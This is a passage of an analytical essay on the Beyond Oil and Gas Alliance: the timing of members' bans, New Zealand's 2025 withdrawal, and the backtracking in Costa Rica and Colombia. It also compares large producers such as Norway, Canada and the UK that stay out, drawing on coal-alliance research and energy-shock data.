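| Quebec | Announced October 2021; law, April 2022 | November 2021 | Immediate ban | None | Revoked, with compensation | Statute |
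| Wales | December 2018 | November 2021 | None | None | Continue | Policy |
| Washington State | Coastal leasing ban; fracking ban, 2019 | November 2022 | None | None | None producing | Statutes and policy |
| Four Pacific states | No industry to regulate | By December 2023 | None | None | None producing | BOGA commitment |

Seven of the ten members with a measure of their own had it in place before they joined the core tier. Denmark, Quebec and Sweden legislated after joining, but Denmark was carrying out an agreement that was almost a year old at the launch, and Quebec had announced its decision three weeks before the launch. Only Sweden's measure might have begun with membership, and its government may have started work on the law before joining.

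BOGA may still have influenced these measures. It requires such commitments for entry, so we would expect most of them to come before membership. Denmark and Costa Rica were also looking for members by August 2021, and the prospect of a launch in Glasgow may have encouraged Quebec to make its announcement when it did. But the dates do count against the idea that governments joined first and then learned to give up licensing. France, for example, banned new exploration almost four years before the alliance launched.

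The second test is how much members gave up. Only Denmark, France, Spain and Ireland were producing oil or gas when they acted. Ireland set no end date, so only three members put a legal limit on existing production, and France and Spain were producing little. Quebec can count as a fourth case of real sacrifice because it cancelled rights to known deposits, although nobody had shown that they would be profitable to develop. Greenland gave up the chance of a discovery, which may be worth a great deal or nothing.

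Four of the 14 gave up production or known deposits, and only Denmark gave up a substantial amount of existing business.

### Why some states move first

Peter Newell, who joined van Asselt in arguing for an international agreement on fossil fuel supply, has also worked with the political scientist Angela Carter on why some governments act before others. Newell and Carter observe that rich countries with few reserves, or little dependence on them, have led most national bans on oil and gas, and then ask what gives a government both the freedom and the political support to act.

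Part of their answer is economic independence. A government that relies on aid, foreign investors or export revenue from fuel is less able to refuse extraction, and investment treaties can make a refusal expensive. Newell and Carter report that delegates from developing countries, at a private meeting during the UN climate talks, said they favoured an international framework to limit production. Many were wary of saying so publicly because they feared antagonising donors. Ministries within a government also disagree about extraction, and energy and finance ministries usually have more influence than environment ministries.

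Newell and Carter also look at how strong the industry is and who opposes it. New technologies weaken established companies and create businesses with an interest in change. Governments can reduce resistance further with retraining or regional aid. Campaigners often begin with a single project or with fracking and use each success to ask for more. They call this a "stepping stone" process.

France, Ireland and Quebec fit the last part of that account very well. In each case, campaigners won a narrower ban before the government accepted a wider one. France banned fracking in 2011 and passed its general law in 2017. Ireland banned onshore fracking in 2017, stopped offering new oil exploration licences in 2019 and extended the ban to gas in 2021. Quebec closed the St Lawrence to drilling in 2011 and the rest of the province in 2022.

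Denmark is a better example of a weakening industry. DONG, the state-controlled energy company, sold its oil and gas business to INEOS in 2017 and became Ørsted, a wind power company. A.P. Møller-Mærsk, which had held the original Danish concession since 1962, sold its oil company to Total the following year. By the time the parties negotiated, Denmark's two best-known energy companies had largely left the business the parties were planning to close. The aid for Esbjerg also matches what Newell and Carter say about buying support.

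Greenland fits the pattern of rich, independent first movers less well. It depends on a large annual grant from Denmark, and many of its politicians had hoped that oil would pay for independence, so Newell and Carter's account implies that it had strong reasons to keep exploring. It probably stopped because companies had spent heavily and found little, which left a new government with environmental commitments less to lose. The Pacific states don't fit the pattern either. They had no oil and gas industry to resist them, and rising seas give them an unusually strong interest in persuading others to stop.

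The theory also explains decisions after the fact better than it predicts them. The Netherlands is rich, has a diversified economy and faced years of protest over earthquakes at its Groningen gas field, which it has closed. But it still supports new gas production in the North Sea and has not joined BOGA.

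## What happens when a member reverses its policy?

New Zealand is the only government known to have left BOGA, and Greenpeace's *New Zealand first country to back out* called its withdrawal "a global first". Costa Rica and Colombia have also moved away from the alliance's aims after electing new presidents, but neither appears to have left.

### How New Zealand left

New Zealand was an associate member solely because of its 2018 ban on new offshore exploration. After the October 2023 election, a coalition led by Christopher Luxon's National Party took office promising to repeal the ban. According to the alliance's *New Zealand leaves the Beyond Oil & Gas Alliance*, the alliance opened talks with the incoming government and told it that passing the repeal would breach New Zealand's membership commitment and mean leaving.

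Publicly, however, the climate change minister, Simon Watts, said in April 2024 that the government had no plans to leave, as Rose (2024) reported in *No plans to exit Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance*. Before the COP29 climate summit that November, he told the news site Newsroom that he did not expect New Zealand to have to leave even after the repeal. The campaigner David Tong disagreed in Oil Change International's *New Zealand will no longer qualify as a BOGA member*.

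Watts later told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that there had been "some limited dialogue" with the secretariat after the election, and that officials still thought New Zealand could qualify on other grounds (*Government told after election it would have to quit fossil fuel group*, 2025). A meeting after his public statement made it clear that the secretariat disagreed. BOGA dates the start of the talks but not the warning, so New Zealand may have received a firm "no" only in late 2024. Even so, the government knew for months before it left that BOGA would not accept the repeal.

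In June 2025 the government told the other members that the repeal was coming, and on 21 June it withdrew without an announcement. The trade publication Carbon News broke the story and Watts then confirmed it, according to RNZ's *NZ pulls out of global coalition for phasing out fossil fuels* (2025). Parliament passed the repeal on 31 July, according to Oil Change International's *New Zealand government overturns ban on new offshore oil and gas exploration* (2025). NZ Herald's *Repeal of 2018 oil and gas exploration ban passes final reading* reported a vote of 68 to 54, with every coalition party in favour and every opposition party against. New Zealand left 40 days before the repeal would have put it in breach, so BOGA never had to remove it.

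### Did New Zealand have to go?

The officials had a better argument than their critics allowed, because any one of BOGA's five steps is enough for an associate.

Watts doesn't seem to have said publicly which other step he had in mind, but it was probably subsidy reform. In November 2024 New Zealand joined an international coalition to phase out fossil fuel subsidies (Tilly, 2024, *COP29*). Six months later the government's budget set aside NZ$200 million to invest alongside companies in new gas fields, which is hard to describe as subsidy reform. The option of signalling an interest in future commitments had expired at the end of 2024. That left the two steps on public finance, one for production abroad and one for fossil fuel research. If New Zealand had taken either, it met the requirement as literally worded.

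BOGA held instead that a government must keep the commitment that earned its place and can't later substitute another. This is the more sensible reading, because otherwise a country could reopen its entire seabed and remain an associate by cutting a research budget. But the published conditions don't state this explicitly, and BOGA has no tribunal to decide between the two readings. The government gave way in what Watts called a "principled decision to withdraw", so the question remains open and another associate could make the same argument.

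### What leaving cost

BOGA imposed no penalty on New Zealand, and its published rules don't provide for one. Watts told RNZ that he expected no significant damage to the country's reputation. He had asked the foreign ministry to tell Pacific countries in advance, and he said no country had complained. In a Newsroom interview relayed by B2B News' *NZ ends membership in Oil and Gas Pact* (2025), Shane Jones, the resources minister, called the alliance "a women's knitting group" and argued that it had no binding power, which is legally correct.

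The more serious threat came from trade agreements. The day before the exit became news, the opposition Green Party released legal advice that the NZ$200 million gas fund was a "clear breach" of the Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability, which New Zealand had signed with Costa Rica, Iceland and Switzerland in November 2024. This was a legal opinion published by a political opponent, and it concerned the fund rather than the repeal or the exit from BOGA.

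A commentary on the University of Waikato's *COP30* page argued that the New Zealand government's lack of climate ambition was undermining its free-trade agreements. It cited the agreement with the European Union, under which two-way trade had reached a record $21.6 billion a year. Greenpeace also warned of a backlash from trading partners. Any partner that did object would have leverage, because New Zealand wants access to its market, whereas BOGA itself had nothing comparable to withhold.

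### New permits and the 2026 election

The repeal has already created rights that a new ban might not remove. In 2026 the government granted the Australian company EnZed Energy the first offshore exploration permit since the repeal (Jose, *New Zealand greenlights offshore exploration, first after reversing ban*). The 12-year permit covers part of the Taranaki Basin and could run until 2038. EnZed will begin by studying existing seismic data and may never drill.

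Seven companies had applied for offshore rights before the November election. The Labour Party had promised to restore the ban but honour existing permits, which gave companies a good reason to get permits before the vote. This resembles the green paradox, although the companies were rushing to get permits, not yet to extract oil or gas.

The Greens went further and promised to revoke any permit the government granted. In NZ Herald's *Govt reopens oil and gas exploration nationwide after 2018 ban*, an industry representative said investors needed confidence that the new policy would survive a change of government. Because no government can guarantee that, the prospect of another ban may deter some drilling even while exploration is legal, just as the prospect of repeal weakened the original ban.

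The election on 7 November 2026 left the matter unsettled. Luxon's coalition won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to ETV Bharat's *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election Leaves Centrist Newcomer* (2026). Labour and its allies won 58. The Opportunity Party, a centrist party new to parliament, won the other seven. Its support would give Luxon a majority but leave Labour's side one seat short.

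Opportunity has called climate action one of its "bottom lines", according to Yeni Şafak's *New Zealand coalition loses majority in final election count*, but that may not include the offshore ban. Luxon needs Opportunity as well as his other partners, ACT and New Zealand First, which both voted for the repeal. At the end of November he was still leading a caretaker government, which cannot take significant decisions on its own except in an emergency, according to *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026).

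New Zealand could probably rejoin as an associate if it restored the ban, even with EnZed's permit in force, because associate membership is open to countries with partial moratoria. BOGA has said it remains open to dialogue, but the repeal still stands and the country is outside the alliance.

### Costa Rica keeps its ban and gives up the lead

Costa Rica helped to found BOGA while relying on a ban that any president could cancel. Human Rights Watch's *Costa Rica’s Fossil Fuel Ban Hangs by a Thread* traces the ban to a dispute over a late-1990s concession covering more than 10 per cent of the country's territory. The Constitutional Court annulled the onshore part in 2000 because the government had not consulted local communities properly. In 2002 the environmental authority rejected the impact assessment for the offshore part, and President Abel Pacheco then banned oil and gas operations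 by decree. Governments tried to reopen exploration in 2006 and 2011, but public opposition forced them to renew the ban instead. It now runs until 2050.

President Carlos Alvarado's government, which launched BOGA with Denmark, had promised in its 2020 climate plan to turn the moratorium into law, but its bill never passed. In April 2022, five months after the launch, voters elected Rodrigo Chaves, a conservative economist. During the campaign he had opposed exploring for oil but called gas "a technical question", and he praised Norway's management of its resources. Sam Goodman, a campaigner quoted in Climate Home News' *Costa Rica’s ‘leave it in the ground’ policy in doubt after election*, thought gas exploration would do limited direct harm, but he was more worried about how it would look if a co-chair of BOGA started searching for gas.

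Chaves left the moratorium in place but gave up Costa Rica's leadership of BOGA. Franz Tattenbach, his environment minister, explained the decision in Climate Home News' *Costa Rica backs away from leading oil and gas phaseout coalition* in November 2022. Costa Rica would stay in BOGA, he said, but would no longer have "a leading voice". He thought stopping deforestation would do more for the climate and serve the country better than telling others about its ban. The government kept enforcing the decree but would not try to put it into law, according to EcoAméricas' *Costa Rica no longer clean-energy “lead singers”*.

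The formal handover is harder to date. In August 2023 the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities' *Colombia joins Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance* (2023) still described BOGA as co-chaired by Denmark and Costa Rica, though that wording may have been out of date. Quebec later took Costa Rica's place and calls itself BOGA's "subnational co-chair". Denmark is now the only national government in the chair, and both co-chairs are wealthy, which is awkward for an alliance that needs to persuade poorer producers that a phase-out can be fair to them.

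The ban came under more pressure. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2023 Costa Rica's business federation asked the government to issue a decree legalising "sustainable oil and gas extraction", and that President Chaves sought Norway's cooperation on exploration. Four former presidents publicly rejected the idea. In November 2025, during the COP30 summit, the government deleted the promise to legislate from its climate plan.

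Laura Fernández succeeded Chaves on 8 May 2026. He became her minister of the presidency and of finance, and her supporters hold 31 of the legislature's 57 seats, according to Swissinfo's *La presidenta de Costa Rica elimina por decreto beneficios*. The moratorium still appears to be in force.

Fernández could reopen the country to oil and gas exploration just by signing a decree. Her attempt to reopen a gold mine shows what protection a law might add. She wants to allow open-pit mining at Crucitas, in the north, which requires a new law. Her side has a majority, but opposition parties have held up the bill with motions, as El Financiero's *Laura Fernández impulsa referendo sobre minería en Crucitas* reported. She has turned to a referendum instead, which also needs the legislature's approval.

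Legislators have introduced three bills to close that gap. The most advanced, Bill 23.579, would ban permits and concessions for exploration or extraction anywhere in the country, but Fernández's majority could vote it down. Costa Rica still issues no licences, and core members don't have to lead BOGA or even speak well of it, so the country has probably broken none of its promises to the alliance.

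### Colombia

Colombia joined BOGA as a friend on 31 August 2023. It was Latin America's third-largest oil producer, and crude oil made up about 32 per cent of its exports, according to the Danish ministry. President Gustavo Petro's government had announced in late 2022 that it would grant no new exploration licences, as IISD's *Gas Prospects in Colombia* recounts. Because this was a decision about which contracts to sign, a successor could reverse it by signing new ones.

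On 21 June 2026 Abelardo de la Espriella defeated an ally of Petro in the presidential run-off. He had promised more oil production and "fracking to the max" (Dunne 2026, *What change of power in Colombia could mean for world's fossil-fuel transition*). By November his government had left the separate coalition that Colombia had helped to launch at Santa Marta in April. Ireland's climate department confirmed the withdrawal, but the Colombian presidency and environment ministry did not answer questions about it (Grattan, *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia*).

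Neither Colombia nor BOGA appears to have announced an exit like New Zealand's. BOGA would also find it harder to insist on one. New Zealand was an associate, so BOGA could point to a bill that would repeal a particular measure. Colombia is a friend and has no such measure to repeal, so BOGA would have to decide how much a government must do, or undo, before it loses that status. Silence may suit both sides, since Colombia loses nothing by staying on the list and BOGA avoids announcing a second departure.

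The organisers of the Santa Marta process expected this kind of trouble. Stientje van Veldhoven, the Dutch climate minister, told Dunne that a new pair of countries would host the summit each year, supported by existing secretariats that don't change with elections. Ireland and Tuvalu, both core members of BOGA, are taking over from Colombia and the Netherlands. This lets the meetings continue after a host changes its mind, but it doesn't stop the former host from drilling.

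### What protects a phase-out at home

So far, Costa Rica's decree has lasted longer than New Zealand's law, which counts against the usual advice, including IISD's, that governments should legislate a phase-out.

The advice is still sound, because a law at least slows a reversal. New Zealand's government took 21 months from the election to the final vote on repeal, whereas a president can cancel a decree in a day. But a law lasts only until a majority votes to repeal it. New Zealand's parliament has a single house, and its parties had split cleanly over the ban.

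The two countries also had very different reasons to drill. New Zealand has a gas industry and customers who depend on it. Its proven and probable gas reserves fell by 23 per cent in a year, to 731 petajoules at the start of 2026, the lowest level in more than two decades of records. Costa Rica has never found a significant commercial deposit, and renewables generate nearly 90 per cent of its electricity. Chaves could therefore talk about exploration for four years without a domestic industry pressing him to go ahead with it.

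The new governments in New Zealand and Colombia mainly cited gas shortages to justify reversing policy. Watts told parliament that the 2018 ban had led "directly" to New Zealand's supply constraints and volatile prices. Fabio Arjona, Colombia's environment minister, said that his predecessors' restrictions had contributed to shortages and pushed some industries towards dirtier fuels.

These claims are probably overstated. New Zealand's ban left onshore Taranaki open, and companies often need many years to turn a new offshore permit into a producing field, so the permits the government withheld after 2018 might have supplied little gas by 2025. Petro's halt was even more recent. Watts's claim that the ban had sent a "chilling message" to investors is more plausible, since the ban may have discouraged spending on fields that were still open.

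BOGA had faced the same argument in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted energy markets. It accepted that "limited increases in production" from existing capacity might be necessary, but said new licences would not help in the crisis because the fields would take years to start producing. That is a good answer to concerns about the next winter, but a minister worried about gas supplies in the 2030s could fairly reply that the delay is a reason to start exploring now.

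Denmark has handled this pressure differently. Six parties signed its 2020 agreement, and two years later the Danish campaigner Mattias Söderberg told Climate Home News that BOGA was a priority for all but two small right-wing parties. Ministers are considering a licence extension, but even that would keep the 2050 end date and the ban on new licensing rounds. Cross-party support has probably done more to protect those two limits than BOGA membership has.

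### Was BOGA right to enforce its rule?

The exit can also count in BOGA's favour. If New Zealand had stayed, the associate tier would have included a government that was reopening its seabed and helping to pay for new gas fields. Outsiders could then have learned very little from a country's membership. BOGA held to its condition even though it lost a founding member and one of its only two associates. Chlöe Swarbrick, co-leader of New Zealand's Greens, said it had never been credible for Watts to claim that the country could stay while it gutted the policies that had earned it a place.

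I think that defence is right about the rule, but BOGA could have used the rule better. New Zealand remained a member for about 20 months after electing a government that had promised the repeal. BOGA had some excuse for waiting, since the government had not yet repealed the ban. But it could have publicly contradicted Watts when he said in November 2024 that membership could continue.

BOGA published its account only after the exit. A statement eight months before the final vote would have let the bill's opponents cite the loss of membership as a consequence of passing it. It might also have ended the private talks. The coalition had the votes to pass the bill in any case.

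BOGA could withhold only one thing of value from Colombia, its support from the BOGA Fund. But even the whole $20 million fund would be trivial for an oil exporter of Colombia's size, and cutting off the money would mostly hurt the people in Colombia who are still planning for a transition.

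## Why have large producers stayed out?

BOGA has never recruited a government ready to withdraw enough oil or gas to affect world supply. Murphy made this point at the launch in *Beyond Oil initiative fails to secure major producers as members*, and AFP repeated it a year later. Colombia, which pumped 749,000 barrels of oil a day in 2025, is the biggest producer to have joined in any tier, but it is a "friend" of the alliance and has not promised to limit output.

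### How much oil and gas do members produce?

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts world oil output in 2025 at 100.59 million barrels a day and Denmark's at 72,000, slightly less than the Danish Energy Agency's figure. The review has no separate entries for France, Spain, California or Chile. For France and Spain, the table uses their output when they passed their laws, which was 15,000 barrels a day for France and 1,000 for Spain. It uses a rounded 300,000 for California, which is probably too high, and a nominal 5,000 for Chile. The other members produce little or no oil. Each row adds a group to the ones above it.

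| Members counted | Oil added, barrels a day | Running total | Share of world oil | Share of world gas, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core members | Denmark 72,000; France 15,000; Spain 1,000 | 88,000 | 0.09% | 0.8% |
| Plus the associate | California 300,000 | 388,000 | 0.39% | 0.9% |
| Plus friends except Colombia | Italy 80,000; Chile 5,000 | 473,000 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| Plus Colombia | 749,000 | 1,222,000 | 1.2% | 1.4% |

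The figure for core members can't be far wrong. The European Union produced 324,000 barrels a day, of which Denmark, Italy and Romania accounted for 208,000. Even if France and Spain had produced all the rest, core members would account for only 0.19 per cent of the world total.

The figures in the gas column are upper limits. Every core member with significant gas production is in the EU, which produced 1.22 exajoules of gas, or 0.8 per cent of the world total of 151.07. The core members' true share is probably nearer 0.1 per cent, because the Netherlands and Romania, which are not members, produce about half of the EU's gas. California adds roughly 0.15 exajoules. Chile and Colombia are net importers, so they must produce less than the 0.28 and 0.42 exajoules they use.

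World oil output grew by 3.4 million barrels a day in 2025, about 39 times what all the core members produce. Canada's output grew by 269,000 barrels a day, three times the core total. If every core member had shut its wells on 1 January, the effect on the world market would have been hard to detect.

### What does a government gain and lose by joining?

A government has reason to join if the benefits of membership outweigh the costs:

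*reputation abroad + political gain at home + money received + penalties avoided > lost revenue + lost jobs + lost energy security*

This sum includes only the changes that membership causes. A government that has already decided to stop licensing has accepted most of the costs on the right-hand side, so joining adds very little to them.

The next table compares two invented countries. All the numbers are illustrative, and putting a dollar value on reputation or security is artificial. The small producer pumps 50,000 barrels a day from ageing fields, and its promises would cut that output by 10 per cent. The state earns $20 a barrel, so it would lose 50,000 × 365 × 0.10 × $20, or about $37 million a year. The large exporter pumps 2 million barrels a day and has many fields still to develop. It would give up 30 per cent of its output and, at $40 a barrel, lose $8.76 billion a year.

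| Illustrative value, $ million a year | Small declining producer | Large exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation abroad | 30 | 100 |
| Political gain at home | 30 | 50 |
| Money received | 0 | 0 |
| Penalties avoided | 0 | 0 |
| Lost revenue | −37 | −8,760 |
| Lost jobs | −10 | −1,000 |
| Lost energy security | −5 | −500 |
| Net result | +8 | −10,110 |

The small producer joins, but it gains only $8 million by doing so. It would stay out if a gas crisis raised the value it places on energy security from $5 million to $15 million. If, for its own reasons, it had already stopped licensing and set an end date for extraction, it would gain about $60 million by joining, which may be why most core members adopted their policies before they joined.

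No plausible gain in reputation would persuade the large exporter to join. Even if its reputational gain were ten times larger, it would still be more than $9 billion a year worse off. It would lose $24 million of revenue a day, and the entire $20 million BOGA Fund would not cover one day of that loss.

BOGA gives large producers little incentive to join. Its published membership conditions include no tariff, boycott or other penalty for outsiders. Members get advice, contacts and publicity, but the main benefit, slightly slower warming, goes to everyone. Outsiders may even do better than members, since they can sell their own oil at whatever higher price results from members producing less.

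### Who joined the coal alliance?

The best evidence on this kind of decision comes from an older club, the Powering Past Coal Alliance, which the United Kingdom and Canada launched in 2017. Its members promise to phase out coal power stations that don't capture their carbon dioxide and to build no more of them. *Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019) studied the alliance when it had 30 national and 22 subnational members with 4.4 per cent of the world's coal power capacity.

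To estimate how much members had given up, they first used a database of power stations to compare the age at which each country had promised to close its plants with the age at which its plants had usually retired since 2000. Most members had promised to close their plants at about the age when they would have closed anyway. The promises would avoid about 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, roughly 1/150 of what the world's existing coal plants were on course to emit. The estimate ranged from 0.1 to 4.5 billion tonnes, depending on how long plants were assumed to last.

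The researchers then looked for what distinguished members from non-members. They took the 69 countries that got at least 1 per cent of their electricity from coal, 14 of which were members, and ran a logistic regression, a method that estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. They tested 11 characteristics:

- coal's share of electricity, its share of other energy use outside transport, coal production per person, and how far the country relied on its own coal;
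- the average age of coal plants, growth in electricity demand, and the share of renewables other than hydropower;
- income per person, air pollution, EU membership, and a Freedom House score for how well government functions.

Countries with high incomes and high Freedom House scores were more likely to be members, and countries with strong coal sectors were less likely. The Freedom House score measures whether elected officials govern openly, without corruption or undue outside influence. People in member countries breathed cleaner air than people elsewhere, so pollution probably did not drive governments to join. The simplest model that fitted the data well used only coal's share of electricity and the Freedom House score.

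Jewell and colleagues concluded that an affordable "entrance fee" may matter more than lucrative membership benefits. The median coal fleet was 33 years old in member countries, 12 in China and 14 in India. Over a decade, electricity demand had grown by an average of 1.5 per cent in member countries and had more than doubled in China. A low entrance fee was not enough on its own, because a government close to the coal industry can subsidise old plants instead of closing them.

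Fourteen members is a small sample for testing 11 characteristics, especially when many of the characteristics are correlated, as wealth and clean government are. The study therefore can't measure exactly how much each one matters. There were also exceptions. The Netherlands promised to close three plants that had opened only in 2015, and Germany, not yet a member, was also planning to close some young plants, with a proposed €40 billion in aid for its coal regions.

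### Did the finding hold up?

The model gave only five of the 18 largest coal-burning countries more than a 5 per cent chance of joining: Spain, Germany, Japan, the United States and Australia. Germany joined within months, Spain followed, and the United States joined in December 2023 under President Biden, though his successor has promoted coal. Japan and Australia are still outside. Getting three of the five right is a good result for a model that mostly gave these countries low odds. But South Korea, which was not one of the five, joined in November 2025 with one of the world's largest coal fleets, so having a large fleet is not an absolute barrier to joining.

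In a later study, *Coal-exit alliance must confront freeriding sectors to propel Paris-aligned momentum*, Bi, Bauer and Jewell (2023) examined whether the coal-exit alliance could keep growing under its own momentum. They built the link between national circumstances and membership into a model of the world's energy economy, so that each country's likelihood of joining changed as the simulated economies did. Under existing policies, the modelled chance of the alliance becoming global was below 5 per cent. The model also showed a weakness in the pledge, which covers only power stations. If they burn less coal, it gets cheaper, and steelworks and other industries may burn more, even inside member countries.

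The finding about cost also applies to oil and gas, probably more strongly. The coal alliance limits what countries burn, so a member that imports its coal spends less on imports when it closes a plant. BOGA asks governments to stop producing something they could sell. Countries also have ready substitutes for coal power, but an exporter can't quickly replace petroleum revenue in its budget.

The finding about government is harder to transfer. Oil income can make a government less open, because leaders who live on it depend less on taxpayers. This makes the cost of quitting and the quality of government hard to separate among exporters. Four rich democracies that joined the coal alliance but not BOGA help to separate them. The United Kingdom and Canada founded the coal alliance, the Netherlands joined early, and Norway, which burns almost no coal for electricity, joined in December 2023.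 Their institutions are the same in both cases, so the difference must lie mainly in what they would have to give up to join each alliance.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom hosted the summit where BOGA launched, but declined to join. It was then producing 874,000 barrels of oil a day, about 1 per cent of the world total. Boris Johnson's government argued that no other significant producer had done as much to support its industry's gradual transition, and that the country would still need oil and gas, though in declining amounts. It preferred to test new licensing rounds against a "climate compatibility checkpoint". After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government opened a new round in October 2022, citing energy security, and regulators eventually awarded more than 80 licences.

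Labour reversed the policy after winning the 2024 election. It had promised in its manifesto to issue no licences for new fields, because they would "not take a penny off bills". Ministers kept the promise in their November 2025 North Sea plan but added "transitional energy certificates", which let companies produce from areas next to existing fields if no new exploration is needed.

This brings the country close to meeting BOGA's first core condition. The certificates are an obstacle only if BOGA treats them as new concessions, and Denmark, a founding member, also lets companies take over neighbouring blocks. The second condition is harder to meet because Labour promised to manage existing fields "for the entirety of their lifespan", so it can't set an end date that closes a field early. It could still choose a date late enough to affect almost nothing, and Denmark's 2050 end date comes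 fairly close to that.

British oil output fell by almost a quarter between 2021 and 2025, to 669,000 barrels a day. By ending licensing, the government has already made much of the sacrifice that membership would require. If this account of when states join is right, Britain is now the significant producer most likely to join. It hasn't joined, which suggests that membership still carries a political risk, since ministers already face criticism over North Sea jobs and would gain little by adding an international pledge.

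### Norway

Norway produced 2.05 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, which was 2 per cent of world output and about 23 times the combined output of BOGA's core members. It is also Europe's largest gas supplier. Jonas Gahr Støre's government took office a month before BOGA's launch, on a platform that promised the petroleum industry would be "developed, not phased out". Støre has argued that closing the industry would also stop an industrial transition, because Norway needs the same companies and skills for offshore wind and carbon storage.

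Norway's government offers companies new blocks in well-explored areas every year. It can also say that its customers want the gas, since the EU backed continued Norwegian exploration in 2022. The state's net income from petroleum that year exceeded a trillion Norwegian kroner. The Danish ministry had expected Denmark's whole 2020 agreement to cost the state about DKK 13 billion over three decades. Even allowing for an exceptional year, the two governments faced very different decisions.

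Norway has the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, so it could afford to stop extraction more easily than almost any other exporter, which weakens its case for staying out in one respect. By the logic of the coal study, Norway is unusually able to pay the cost of joining, but that cost is also unusually high and has mattered more.

### Canada

Canada produced 6.16 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, about 6 per cent of the world total. Federal ministers have said they do not restrict production because, under the constitution, provinces own most of the oil and gas and decide whether to license it. Provincial control is also why Quebec could join BOGA without the rest of the country. But it only partly explains the federal position, since the federal government controls licensing in northern waters and shares control off the Atlantic coast, where it approved the large Bay du Nord oil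 project in 2022.

Justin Trudeau's Canadian government said it wanted to limit the oil and gas industry's pollution, not its production. It proposed a cap on emissions, which companies could in principle have met while pumping more oil. In November 2025, Mark Carney's government agreed to drop the cap in a memorandum of understanding with Alberta, the main oil province.

CAPP (2026), the Canadian oil industry's main lobby group, said it shared Carney's and Alberta's aim to "grow oil and natural gas production" and build new export infrastructure. It credits the industry with about 450,000 direct and indirect jobs, more than a fifth of Canada's exports by value, and C$116 billion in taxes and royalties between 2022 and 2024. These are a lobby group's figures, and indirect jobs are easy to overcount, but even half as many jobs would make it very hard to set an end date for production.

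### The Netherlands

The Netherlands is a small producer by world standards. It pumps very little oil and produces roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's gas. Its case is useful because it closed the Groningen field, and so has already given up far more gas than Denmark has.

Successive governments have said that as long as the country needs gas, they would rather produce it in the North Sea than import it. They argue that imported liquefied natural gas causes more emissions because companies must cool, ship and rewarm it. In 2022 the government approved a gas project on the German border (Ioualalen, Oil Change International, 2022). In April 2025 it agreed with the industry on measures to speed up North Sea production.

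The Dutch argument assumes that each unit of domestic gas replaces an import. This is more plausible for a small, well-connected gas market than for oil, but some of the extra gas may add to consumption. The government has also led on fossil fuel policy in ways that do not oblige it to stop licensing. It heads an international coalition against fossil fuel subsidies and co-hosted the Santa Marta conference with Colombia in April 2026.

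### Could they have joined as associates?

Lost revenue doesn't fully explain why the United Kingdom, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway stayed out, because all four might have been able to join without cutting their own production. A government can qualify as an associate member by ending public finance for oil and gas production abroad. The first three signed a pledge in Glasgow to end public finance for fossil fuel projects abroad, with limited exceptions, and Norway announced at COP28 that it would join the pledge, as Power Technology reported. Canada has also suspended new licences in its Arctic waters, and the Netherlands no longer opens new areas to gas exploration on land.

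BOGA might have refused large producers. It treated New Zealand's repeal as incompatible with membership, and it would find it hard to justify admitting a government that was expanding production as an associate. But the alliance has been flexible before, accepting Kenya as a friend while Kenya was developing new oil fields.

More probably, these governments don't want to sign BOGA's declaration at all. Signing would commit them to supporting a managed end to production, and campaigners would then quote the declaration against every new licence. Investors might read it as a sign that stricter limits were coming. Joining even the least demanding tier could therefore lead to a more demanding one. BOGA presents this progression as an advantage of its tiers, but it gives governments that want to keep drilling a reason not to join.

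### What did the energy shocks change?

BOGA was three months old when Russia invaded Ukraine. Before 2022, Russia had supplied up to 49 per cent of Europe's gas imports, according to the Energy Institute. The average gas price at the main Dutch trading hub rose from $3.13 per million British thermal units in 2020 to $37.09 in 2022. A second shock followed in late February 2026, when war in the Middle East effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut off oil and gas exports from the Persian Gulf.

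Governments drew opposite conclusions from the same events. The United Kingdom opened its licensing round, while the European Commission proposed building renewables faster and looking for new gas suppliers. In 2026 the Danish government agreed to examine the longer North Sea licences that TotalEnergies wanted, and CAPP cited "a historic energy crisis" as a reason for Canada to move quickly. Two months after the strait closed, governments met in Santa Marta to discuss how to phase out fossil fuels altogether.

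Producers have a reasonable argument for staying out. Domestic gas can reduce the risk of physical shortages, and a distant hostile navy can't block supply from a domestic field that is already running.

BOGA has replied that new fields take a long time to start producing, but price is a better argument. Oil sells on a world market, so a country that produces its own still pays more when the world price rises. Gas markets are more regional. In 2022, American gas averaged $6.38 at the main US hub, a fraction of the European price, because the United States produces more gas than it uses and can export only a limited amount. The United Kingdom also produced a large part of its own gas but paid $24.55, nearly four times as much, because pipelines and shipping tie it to its neighbours. A few more North Sea fields would not have changed that, so Labour's claim about bills is broadly right for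 Britain, though it would be wrong for a producer on the American scale.

An oil shock can weaken demand over time and still create new producers with a reason to resist limits, as happened in the 1970s. World oil consumption grew by 7.8 per cent a year before the 1973 shock and by 2.2 per cent a year after it. After the second shock in 1979, consumption took ten years to recover. But the high prices also paid for much of the early development of the British and Norwegian North Sea.

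Most of BOGA's growth came after the 2022 energy shock, so its recruitment doesn't show that the shock drove governments away. However, the new core members had little or no production. The shock's effect is clearer among governments with oil or gas to extract. New Zealand blamed its offshore ban for gas shortages and left BOGA, and Denmark is reconsidering when its main licences should end. No government is known to have joined since the Strait of Hormuz closed.

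That pattern fits what states stand to gain and lose by joining. High prices increase the revenue a producer gives up, and fear of shortages makes domestic supply more valuable. A country with nothing to extract gives up neither, and a high import bill is one more reason for it to want an end to oil.

### Revenue and development

BOGA answers the fear of lost revenue with its founders' warning about stranded assets, which implies that an exporter can't count on that income anyway. This argument is strongest for a country considering an expensive field that needs decades of sales, and much weaker for a low-cost producer, which could expect to keep selling after its rivals had closed. A government can also reasonably doubt that the world will meet its climate goals, since oil consumption still grew by 1.3 per cent in 2025.

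Poorer producers object that rich countries became wealthy on fossil fuels and now want others to leave theirs in the ground. Power Technology argued in 2023 that Colombia and Kenya's presence in BOGA challenged the idea that low- and middle-income countries need oil to develop. Both countries have since made plans for more oil, which has weakened that example.

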